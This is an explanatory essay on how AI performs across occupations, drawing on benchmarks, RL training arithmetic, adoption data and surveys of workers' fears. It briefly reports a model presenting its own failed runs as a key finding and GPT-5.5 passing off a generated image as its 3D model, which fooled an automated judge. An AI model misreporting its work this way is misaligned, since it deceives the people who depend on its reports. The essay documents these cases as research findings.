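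Epoch AI ran a narrower test, using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards Epoch expects of its employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. One model ran a pilot experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

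Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores.

The result makes AI look less capable than it is, because Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always show AI failing at the rest. The test also covers only one small research organisation. It does show that AI's strengths and weaknesses can differ within a single person's job as well as between occupations.

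### Why training favours work that a computer can check

An example shows how reinforcement learning uses a computer's checks. Suppose a model has to repair a program that prints the wrong dates, and that twelve automatic tests show whether the repair works. One common version of the method goes like this:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts at the repair.
2. A computer runs the tests on each attempt. Three attempts pass all twelve and get a reward of 1. The other five get 0.
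3. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The computer subtracts this from each reward, which leaves +0.625 for the attempts that passed and −0.375 for those that failed.
4. Training adjusts the model in proportion to these numbers, so that it becomes more likely to write what the successful attempts contained and less likely to write what the failures contained.
5. The model moves on to another program, and the process repeats without anyone having to read the code.

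If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every number in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need a very large stock of problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others.

Now suppose the task is a lesson plan on fractions for eleven-year-olds. A computer can't run a lesson plan and return a 1 or a 0. A teacher could grade it, but in GDPval an expert's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 in wages. At that rate, grading eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would cost about $6.9 million, and another expert would often have graded them differently. The real test is whether the pupils end up understanding fractions, but that takes weeks to find out and depends on much besides the plan.

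Developers can use a second model as the grader, which is cheaper but less reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' agreement with each other. The Center for AI Safety had more trouble with an automated judge it had tuned to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while humans passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 presented a picture from an image generator as a view of its own crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to catch the fake. A model trained on the automated judge's verdicts would sometimes earn rewards for fakes. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its verdicts would still provide some training signal, although a poor one.

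AI models also have more data to learn from in programming than in an occupation such as nursing. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, often with its tests and full revision history, whereas nurses' notes are confidential and much of their work on a ward is never written down.

Commercial demand also contributes to the differences between occupations. Transformer found the strong programming results unsurprising, given AI developers' "focus on automating their own jobs". Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark designed to exclude government and real estate and concentrate on fields such as chip design, finance and law. They explain that many tasks aren't worth the price of a top model. This choice can reinforce itself, because developers sometimes train models to do well on existing benchmarks. Parekh (2026),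 in *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, adds that buyers of AI for general office work have no comparable way to measure what they are buying.

Despite these pressures, new models aren't always best at programming. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score in Kan and colleagues' test but did badly at software engineering.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but object that most tests of whether it could automate AI research use verifiable tasks, which reveal little about long, messy projects with no clear finish. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

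METR's latest results also support this, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Even inside AI companies, AI performs much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmark trends imply AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

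None of this compares occupations. Programming includes open-ended work, such as deciding what to build, and nursing includes checkable work, such as calculating a dose. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, how well AI performs in an occupation will depend on how much of each kind of work the occupation includes.

The contrary view is that AI is improving at nearly everything at a similar pace. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence for this view in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks across US occupations. People with experience of the work rated each result from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would just barely accept it without edits. The models met that standard 60% of the time. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of frontier models rose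 from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways this progress could have happened. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a slightly better model suddenly manages tasks that its predecessor nearly always failed. Earlier work by METR found something like this in programming. In a "rising tide", success falls only gently, so a better model does a little better on everything. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, with the chance of success about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task ten times as long, or roughly two points lower for a task twice as long.

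Mertens and colleagues calculate that new models take 2.7 months to match the old success rate on tasks twice as long, faster than the four months in METR's original plot. But because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, the four or five doublings in a year raise the success rate on tasks of a given length by only eight to ten percentage points.

This suggests why programmers might describe AI's progress differently from other people. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within a few months, which seems like a response to a sudden improvement. An office manager whose AI gets eight more tasks in a hundred right each year may barely notice the change, and if she said so, she would be describing her own work accurately.

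Other results also favour broad improvement. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates office work, and across 15 models, those that scored higher on Epoch's general index of AI capability left less work undone (a correlation of −0.82). Overstepping and leaking also became rarer, but more slowly. The Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence against the idea that only checkable work improves. It includes animation and architecture, which have no equivalent of a passing test, yet the best score across all the projects rose by nearly 39 points in thirteen months. Web apps and data analysis may account for some of that rise, but they make up only part of the index.

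Both views can be true, since both kinds of work can improve while the gap between them grows. Mertens and colleagues' data also stop in autumn 2025, before the jump in coding agents that Karpathy described. Anthropic found that Claude users in different occupations expect similar gains over the next year, which fits the rising-tide view, but those are only expectations.

### Where the large differences come from

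Mertens and colleagues found that language models' average success rate ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. They tested only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so the higher figure covers repairers' written work but not the repairs themselves. The raters also came from different fields, and lawyers may be stricter than the others.

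That 19-point range is small compared with the effect of the standard for success and the choice of tasks. In autumn 2025, the best models succeeded on about 70% of Mertens and colleagues' tasks, 47.6% of GDPval's tasks and 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The range is also small compared with the differences in what work people do. Suppose text makes up 80% of a lawyer's work and 10% of a repairer's. At the measured success rates, AI could do about 40% of the lawyer's job and 7% of the repairer's, even though it succeeds more often on the repairer's text tasks.

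Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, give a reason to expect smaller differences than this. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which mental abilities their work requires, and found a core of abilities common to the fields. If jobs need much the same abilities, an AI system's weakness in one of them will cause problems in many occupations. But the researchers left out specialist skills and asked how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demands, so two jobs that both need memory can still differ greatly in how hard they are to automate.

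### How two people can be 50 points apart without either being wrong

A hypothetical programmer and a hypothetical nurse each have ten tasks that take equal time. Each tries the same AI system on all ten, and it can do seven of the programmer's tasks and two of the nurse's. Both count correctly, so when asked how much AI can do, the programmer says 70% and the nurse says 20%.

Each of them is reporting an average over a different set of tasks:

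share AI can do = the sum, over a person's tasks, of w × c

Here w is the share of working time that a task takes, and c is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it can't. The programmer and the nurse agree about c wherever both know the answer. The 50-point difference comes entirely from w, because the programmer spends no time changing dressings and the nurse spends none fixing software.

The disagreement disappears when the question names a task, provided both people have the same system and standard in mind and know how AI does on that task. Both would then say that AI can turn a set of ward notes into a discharge summary that a doctor would sign, but can't put a drip into a dehydrated patient's arm. Their working hours don't affect these answers, so each reports c for that task. The programmer may never have seen a discharge summary, and should then answer "don't know".

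The example can't explain why Anthropic's staff and the public differ over a Nobel-level discovery, because both groups were judging the same thing.

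## Which workers have used current AI, and will the others catch up?

The programmer and the nurse in that example had both tried the same AI system on all of their work, but most real nurses haven't. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 81.2% of computer programmers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses. They surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers online in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Shumer and Karpathy both attribute part of the disagreement about AI to people who had only tried an old or free version. If they are right, some of the disagreement should disappear as more workers start using current systems.

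### Use at work

Bick and colleagues also predicted AI use in each occupation from its theoretical exposure, giving full weight to tasks that need further software. These predictions account for about half of the variation in use between occupations. The table shows some occupations where they are inaccurate.

| Occupation | Use AI at work | Use predicted from theoretical exposure |
|---|---|---|
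| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | 55.1% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |

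Receptionists and medical secretaries do a lot of work that a language model could plausibly help with, but hardly any of them use one. Bick and colleagues did not measure the causes, but they suggest that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold clerical workers back, while chief executives and teachers have more freedom to decide how they work. Some of the stranger figures may also be due to chance, because the table's source includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. In a group that small, a true rate of 50% could easily come out as 30% or 70%.

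Across all occupations, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The rise may not have been steady, since *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that use plateaued in the mid-to-high 30% range in late 2025.

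Much of this use is occasional. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year as of August, but only 32% did so a few times a week and 16% every day. Six months earlier the figures were 50%, 28% and 13%, as Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reported. Daily use in August was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. (Gallup compares industries, so a receptionist at a software company counts as a technology worker.)

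Occupation is still a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI, accounting for less than 20% of the variation between workers in Bick and colleagues' data. Not everyone uses AI even for the tasks that suit it best. The most popular use was reading documents for technical information, and 61.3% of the people who do that task used AI for it. A programmer who answers "yes" to the survey may therefore have used AI for only three of her ten tasks.

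The individual worker matters more. Among people who do the same task, those who use AI for it tend to use it for their other tasks too, and age, education, race and sex explain little of this. Bick and colleagues think people learn to use AI on one task and then apply the skill to others. Workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, but they may have been keener to begin with.

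To get round this problem, Bick and colleagues used the fact that people with similar jobs have different duties. For example, two paralegals might both draft contracts, but one also researches case law, for which about half of workers use AI, while the other also files paper records, for which few do. If the first is more likely to use AI on her contracts, she may well have learned it from the research, since her enthusiasm for AI probably didn't determine her duties. Bick and colleagues estimate that when the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rises by ten percentage points, the chance that the worker uses AI for a given task rises by about five and a half points. This isn't proof, because a keen paralegal could have asked for the research. But if workers do carry AI use from one task to another, it will keep spreading within jobs that include at least one task where AI is plainly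 helpful, which a janitor's job may not.

### "I've tried AI" can mean very different things

Two Claude users may have different systems in mind when they talk about AI. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that its Opus models, then among its most capable, ran 54% of sessions in the programming tool Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in ordinary chat and in Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic did not break these figures down by occupation. Programmers also use chat, and some Claude Code users are not programmers. Still, a professional programmer is much more likely than a lawyer to have spent the day using the stronger models.

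People also use the products differently. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human request in Claude Code. Stronger models in Claude Code don't explain the whole gap, which was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet, a cheaper model. These figures don't show that Claude Code produces better blog posts, but its users see AI finish a job while chat users see a draft they have to keep correcting, so the two groups probably form different impressions of AI.

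Users also differ in whether they have a paid plan. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 373 Americans who use AI for work and asked who pays for it. A third used a service that their employer provided, 11% combined one with their own, and half used either a personal subscription or no subscription. The survey doesn't separate the people in that half who pay for the best models from those who pay nothing. In the same survey, Epoch AI found that paying subscribers used AI for work substantially more than people on free plans. This fits Shumer's complaint, but people who find AI useless for their work also have no reason to pay for it.

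Employers influence whether workers use AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found that use was higher in countries where more workers said their employers encouraged it. Gallup found that in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week, though managers may be more supportive where AI works well. There is less evidence on outright bans. Privacy rules plausibly keep medical secretaries from using AI, but that is a guess.

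A worker whose employer forbids AI can still use it at home, and 55% of American adults under 65 use it outside work. Personal use was more common than professional use in every country that Indeed Hiring Lab surveyed, and in Germany the gap was 13 percentage points. So a medical secretary may know ChatGPT well from planning holidays and helping with homework, but never have seen it handle a referral letter. Her opinion of AI comes from experience, but with a different kind of work and possibly a weaker model.

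### What farmers learned from hybrid corn and pineapples

Economists and sociologists have studied how people come to judge a new technology for most of a century, and the best-known studies are about farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn land that American farmers had planted with hybrid seed. He described each region by when use took off, how fast it then grew and the level it would finally reach. Iowa's farmers switched in the 1930s, and Alabama's began about a decade later.

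Much of that delay came from the supply of seed, not from the farmers' opinions. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and they started where they could sell the most seed. Once suitable seed was available, farmers switched faster where the hybrids were more profitable. Similarly, AI companies concentrated on programming first, and a bank teller may be a late user mainly because nobody has yet built a product for tellers.

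*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1962) lists features that make a technology spread faster. Two of them are trialability, or how easily people can test it on a small scale, and observability, or how easily others can see the results. Chatbots are easy to trial, since anyone can try one in five minutes, but the systems that have impressed programmers are agents with access to a person's files and software. A programmer can run an agent on a copy of her code and see within the hour whether it worked, while a hospital clerk can't do the same with patient records.

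Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, studied Indian farmers in the early years of the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds were new and the main difficulty was learning how to grow them. Profits from the new seeds rose with both a farmer's own experience and the neighbours'. Each farmer therefore had a reason to wait and let the neighbours make the mistakes, and Foster and Rosenzweig found that farmers did not fully consider how much their own experiments helped the village. Office workers have the same incentive to let a colleague find out what AI is good for.

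For *Learning about a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2010) asked pineapple growers in Ghana which other growers they got advice from, and tracked how much fertiliser each one used. When one of a grower's contacts did surprisingly well, the grower moved towards the amount of fertiliser that contact had used. Newcomers to pineapple adjusted the most. The farmers showed no such pattern with crops they had grown for years. If workers learn about AI in the same way, they will learn mostly from others in their own occupation, and a nurse whose colleagues have never used AI will have nobody to copy.

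It isn't obvious that a nurse should copy a programmer. Munshi's *Social Learning in a Heterogeneous Population* (2004) compared Indian wheat growers with rice growers. The new rice varieties were more sensitive to local conditions, so a neighbour's good harvest was weaker evidence about one's own field. Rice growers responded less to their neighbours' results and experimented more themselves. Someone whose job is nothing like coding may be reasoning the same way when she ignores a friend's stories about coding agents.

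AI changes while people are learning about it, a large difference that limits the comparison with farming. In Foster and Rosenzweig's account, every harvest adds to what a farmer knows, and an old harvest is as informative as a recent one because the seed hasn't changed, so averaging four harvests brings the farmer closer to the truth. A careful office manager might test AI on the same kind of work once a year for four years and average the results. If AI improved by nine percentage points a year, her average would be 13.5 points below its current ability, because her tests would be a year and a half old on average. She would get a more accurate estimate by using only her latest test.

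The growers in Ghana also knew roughly what their contacts had put on their fields. AI users often don't know which model they used, as with ChatGPT's voice mode, so a colleague who hears their complaints may draw the wrong conclusion.

### Will the gap in use close?

Suppose that use of AI in an occupation follows the kind of S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted, a logistic curve:

share using AI = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

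Here K is the final level of use, r is the growth rate, t is the date in years, and m is the date when use reaches half its final level. With r = 1.5, use multiplies by about 4.5 a year at first, and its growth slows later.

Now take two occupations with the same r, both heading for 100%, where one starts D years after the other. The gap between them is widest halfway between the dates when each reaches 50%. At that point the leading occupation is exactly as far above 50% as the other is below it:

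- leader = 1 / (1 + e^(−rD/2))
- follower = 1 − leader
- largest gap = leader − follower = tanh(rD/4)

The function tanh, or hyperbolic tangent, is 0 when there is no delay and approaches 1 as the delay gets longer. With r = 1.5 and D = 2 years, the largest gap is tanh(0.75), or about 64 percentage points. A snapshot from a single year could therefore show 82% of workers using AI in one occupation and 18% in another, even though the two differ only by a two-year delay.

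The outcome is different if the second occupation has a lower final level, say 40%, because AI is useful to only some of its workers. The table gives both cases, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Years after the leader reaches 50% | Leader | Follower heading for 100% | Gap | Follower heading for 40% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45 | 2% | 48 |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 64 | 7% | 74 |
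| 2 | 95% | 50% | 45 | 20% | 75 |
| 3 | 99% | 82% | 17 | 33% | 66 |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 4 | 38% | 62 |

The gap nearly vanishes within four years in the first case but settles at 60 points in the second. It widens in both during the first year, so a widening gap alone doesn't show whether an occupation will catch up.

Some occupations are catching up in their use of AI, while others are falling further behind. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, publish quarterly rates of generative AI use at work for broad groups of occupations. In their data, use in computer and mathematical jobs rose from 53.0% in the last quarter of 2024 to 77.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Use in construction and extraction rose from 27.3% to 33.9% over the same period, so the gap between the two groups grew from about 26 percentage points to 44. Managers'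 use rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the gap between them and computer workers shrank from about 15 points to 6.

Managers look like late starters who are catching up, but construction workers don't yet. If use were heading for 100% in both computer jobs and construction, the figures would imply growth rates of about 0.75 and 0.2 a year, respectively. Both are well below the 1.5 in the worked example, and the simple model assumes that they are equal. Construction may be moving more slowly along the same path or approaching a lower final level, and six quarters of data aren't enough to tell which. The series is also noisy. Construction's rate was 43.4% in the third quarter of 2024, so a comparison starting there would show a fall in use.

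A low final level of adoption may reflect how useful a technology is to workers, rather than ignorance or stubbornness. Griliches' farmers adopted hybrid seed where it was profitable. Gallup found that the most common barrier to employees using AI was that they saw no use for it. That may be correct for animal caretakers, whose occupation has an adoption rate of 5.3%. But the final level can also change. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, re-examined the corn figures two decades later and found that nearly every state had come close to full adoption, including states for which Griliches had estimated a lower limit. Hybrids had kept improving in the meantime. AI is improving too, so an estimate of its final level among nurses or builders based on today's systems could easily be too low.

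### Catching up in use without catching up in belief

Someone who tries AI, finds it poor and gives up may never learn that it has improved. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. People whose first experience is good keep using the technology and find out if they were too optimistic, while those who stop after a bad one don't find out if they were too pessimistic. People would still disagree somewhat even if they had all tried the same system on the same day, because AI sometimes fails at things it can usually do.

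A little arithmetic shows how far behind such a belief can fall. Suppose that AI improves by g percentage points a year on some kind of work. If a person's belief stays where it was at the last trial, then:

shortfall in belief = g × (years since the last trial + years by which the system tried was behind the best one)

Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that g is eight to ten points a year for text tasks of a given length, so nine is a reasonable value. An imaginary land surveyor tried a free chatbot in December 2024, when it was a year behind the best paid model, and hasn't tried one since. By December 2026 his belief is 9 × (2 + 1) = 27 points too low, and a year later it will be 36 points too low. Every week, his colleague uses a free chatbot that is always a year behind. Her belief is nine points too low, and still will be in ten years if AI keeps improving at that rate. A third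 surveyor, who uses the newest model every day, doesn't underestimate AI.

Suppose the first surveyor's firm buys mapping software with a small AI feature, and he starts to use it. If Bick and colleagues asked whether he used generative AI for his job, he would say yes. Adoption among surveyors would go up, but his opinion of what the best models can do might not change at all. Similarly, two occupations could both reach 95% adoption and still disagree about AI, because one uses the latest agents and the other uses an old chatbot a few times a year.

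The shortfall can also appear within months, as it would have for any developer who gave up on coding agents shortly before Karpathy changed his mind about them.

But there is good reason to doubt that most people's beliefs are stuck like the first surveyor's. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff and the American public gave similar answers about what AI can do today. If much of the public were still judging AI by a 2024 chatbot, their ratings should have been well below the staff's. People who don't use AI still read about it and hear about it from their children, and some may even overestimate it. Outdated impressions may therefore matter more for judging specific kinds of work, such as an agent rebuilding a code base unattended, than for judging the familiar tasks on a general survey.

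A more direct test would be to ask people who don't use AI when they last tried it, which product they used and for what task, and then compare their judgments with those of current users in the same job. The closest these surveys come is Gallup's question about how often employees use AI. Someone who uses it three times a year has usually tried it within the past four months, which is fairly recent even for this technology. The 47% of employees who use it less often than a few times a year or not at all may have last tried it last winter or in 2023, or may never have tried it.

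## Does using AI at work change what people believe it can do?

A person who uses AI at work sees it succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and a simple model shows what she should conclude. Suppose she wants to know AI's success rate, meaning the share of tasks from her own work that it does acceptably. Before trying it, she has only a vague idea that the rate is somewhere around 50%. Statisticians can write such a belief as a Beta(2,2) distribution, which amounts to pretending that she has already seen two successes and two failures. After n real tasks, s of them successful, her best estimate is:

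estimate = (2 + s) / (4 + n)

Suppose a programmer and an archivist both start with a vague guess that AI succeeds about half the time, and give that guess as much weight as having seen two successes in four tasks. The programmer then tries AI on 40 tasks and sees it succeed on 32, so her estimate becomes 34/44, or about 77%. The archivist uses AI only occasionally. He tries it on four tasks and it succeeds on one, so his estimate becomes 3/8, or about 38%. Their estimates differ by about 40 percentage points, even though both reasoned correctly from what they saw.

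The archivist should be less sure of his opinion, though. Experience gets a weight of n/(n + 4) in the estimate, and the starting belief gets the rest. That weight is 91% for the programmer and 50% for the archivist. One more success would raise his estimate by seven points and hers by half a point. If workers learn this way, people who have barely used AI should change their minds the most.

More use wouldn't necessarily bring their estimates together. Suppose the archivist tries 36 more tasks. If AI is as good at his work as at hers and he has been unlucky so far, it will succeed on about 29 of them, and his estimate will rise to 73%. If it succeeds on only a quarter of archive tasks, his estimate will fall to 27% and the gap will widen to 50 points.

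The model makes learning look easier than it is. It assumes that AI stays the same from the first task to the last and that people can tell when it has helped them, though programmers in one METR study sometimes couldn't. It also doesn't explain why one person tries AI on 40 tasks and another on four. Heavy users may have thought highly of AI before they used it heavily, as may be true of the Claude users who delegate most.

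### What fear of job loss can measure

Few surveys ask workers to estimate a success rate. Many more ask whether they expect to lose their jobs to AI, and some researchers treat the answer as a sign of what workers have learned about the technology. The connection is loose. Roughly:

chance of losing the job to AI = a × b

Here a is the chance that AI becomes able to do enough of the job in time, and b is the chance that the employer then dismisses the worker. Someone who answers 25% may think that both are 50%, or that AI will certainly be able to do her job but her employer will probably keep her anyway. If she started using AI because her employer bought it to save money, her estimate of b may have risen while her estimate of a stayed the same.

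Hartley and colleagues provide the most detailed American evidence on how using AI at work relates to fear of losing a job to it. They surveyed 25,146 US workers in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026, about 7,500 of whom used generative AI for their jobs. Respondents estimated the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20% overall, 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Much of the difference came from workers who saw little risk, since 53% of non-users put the probability below 5%, compared with 40% of users.

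The seven-point gap between users and non-users is not strong evidence that people learn what AI can do by using it. Hartley and colleagues asked non-users the question in only one wave, March 2026, so the two averages may not cover the same months. Users also tend to do different work from non-users. People in occupations with higher theoretical exposure to AI gave an average of 21%, and people in less exposed occupations gave 16%, whether or not they used AI.

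Hours of use are more informative. Among users, an extra ten hours a week with AI was associated with a 3.2 percentage point increase in perceived risk, after Hartley and colleagues adjusted for sex, race, age, education and broad occupation group. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, so someone who spent 20 would be expected to give an answer about five points higher. This fits the idea that people become more impressed with AI as they use it more. But the occupation groups are broad. A paralegal and a judge are both in the legal group, and the paralegal may use AI more and also have better reason to fear it, even if using it changed neither person's view.

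Hartley and colleagues also divided users at the median level of fear and compared what they used AI for:

| Task | More fearful users | Less fearful users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

They suggest that people who use AI to draft text see it as speeding up their own work, while people who watch it write code see it doing the core of their job. But for some people, writing is the core of the job. Lawyers and marketing agents are among the occupations that most often use AI for writing, but the lawyers who used AI put their risk at 10.9% on average and the marketing agents at 38.4%. The survey reached only 14 marketing agents, so the second figure is very uncertain. A large difference would still make sense, since lawyers may think AI drafts well but feel safe because the law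 protects their position.

Workers can't have learned this fear from a wave of layoffs, because Hartley and colleagues found no sign of one. They compared occupations with higher and lower theoretical exposure to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In occupations where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. That fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out one of more than about 8%. They also detected no effect on moves from work into unemployment. When they instead measured exposure by records of how people use Claude, postings showed a statistically significant fall of about 11%. They distrust that result because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI.

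This evidence doesn't show that the fears are mistaken. The survey asked about the next two years, while the job-posting data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell whether workers are correctly forecasting something that hasn't happened yet or misreading their own experience. The evidence does make direct experience a more plausible source of the fear, although workers could also have picked it up from news that large companies blamed AI for their layoffs.

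### A larger survey with the opposite result

In the Public Record survey, the people who used AI least were the most worried that it would cause job loss. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. This might suggest that using AI makes people less worried.

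Much of the conflict comes from how the questions were worded. Hartley and colleagues asked people how likely they were to lose their own jobs. Anthropic showed people a list of 20 possible harms from AI, asked which ones concerned them, and counted everyone who was at least somewhat worried. Someone who thinks their own job is safe but is somewhat worried about their neighbours' jobs would be among Anthropic's worried 64%, but would give Hartley and colleagues a number close to zero.

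Workers' fears for their own jobs can differ widely from their expectations for their industry. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of household heads, found that 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. A regular AI user could rate the risk to her own job higher than a non-user does and still worry less about other people's jobs.

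The surveys also covered different populations. Hartley and colleagues surveyed workers who had heard of generative AI, whereas Anthropic included retired people, students and the unemployed, so many of its respondents who never use AI have no job, unlike those who use it at work every day. Education, however, makes the conflict harder to explain. Worry about job loss was nearly ten points more common among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education. Since educated people use AI more, this should have made daily users look more worried than they did.

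Selection probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Daily users at work were also less worried about people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking (46% versus 62%). That 16-point gap is the same as the one for job loss, although the two fears have little to do with each other. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were less worried about all 20 harms. The list included surveillance and terrorism, and using AI for tasks like summarising meetings teaches people little about terrorism. These users also had more trust in every institution Anthropic asked about, including the federal government. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. It looks as though the people who took up AI were already cheerful and trusting, and would have worried less anyway.

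Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may also matter, either because it reveals AI's limits or because it teaches people to work alongside AI. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same workers both questions before and after they start using AI.

In the Public Record, people also rated how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks today. For research, 75% said AI was as good as a human or better, and 44% said the same for service and support, the lowest-rated task. These ratings are high for a public that often doesn't use AI at work, and they are consistent with Sacher and colleagues' finding that the public and Anthropic's staff give similar answers about the present. Anthropic's summary doesn't compare users with non-users, so the ratings don't show whether using AI changed anyone's mind.

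For most of the tasks, a majority of people wanted no AI involvement in their own job. Nearly half wanted none even in research and data analysis, where they thought AI was at its best. But they were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it did well. This is a reason to expect people's beliefs about AI to influence whether they use it, which is the reverse of learning what AI can do by using it.

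Respondents rated AI highly, but only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 43% trusted independent experts.

### Are the people AI helps most also the most afraid?

If workers learn from watching AI, those it helps most should rate its abilities highest, and they might also be the most afraid. Two surveys on this found curves with opposite shapes.

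Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to analyse open-ended interviews with 80,508 Claude users. About a fifth of them voiced concern about economic displacement. For every ten points of observed exposure to AI in their occupation, people were 1.3 percentage points more likely to describe a threat to their own job. Elementary school teachers, for example, were less worried than software engineers. Among people whose work AI had sped up, those who sped up more were more likely to feel threatened.

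But people whom AI had slowed down also felt more threatened, so the curve is U-shaped. Some of them were artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their work but expected it to spread through their field. They felt threatened despite having a low opinion of AI's abilities.

The respondents all had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part. Most weren't asked directly about job threats or their occupations, so Claude had to infer both from what they mentioned. The threefold difference in job threat between the most and least exposed quarters is probably too large to be an artefact of this method, but the finer shape of the curve might be.

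The Boston Fed found a hump-shaped relationship, rather than a U-shaped one, between feeling more productive at work since the introduction of AI and fearing losing one's job to it. After adjusting for income, industry, education and other characteristics, it estimated the likelihood of this fear at 6.4% among people who strongly disagreed that they were more productive, 21.2% among those who were neutral, and 6.1% among those who strongly agreed. The people in the middle also most often reported new and unmanageable expectations at work. The researchers think these people were using AI without getting much out of it and were afraid of falling behind.

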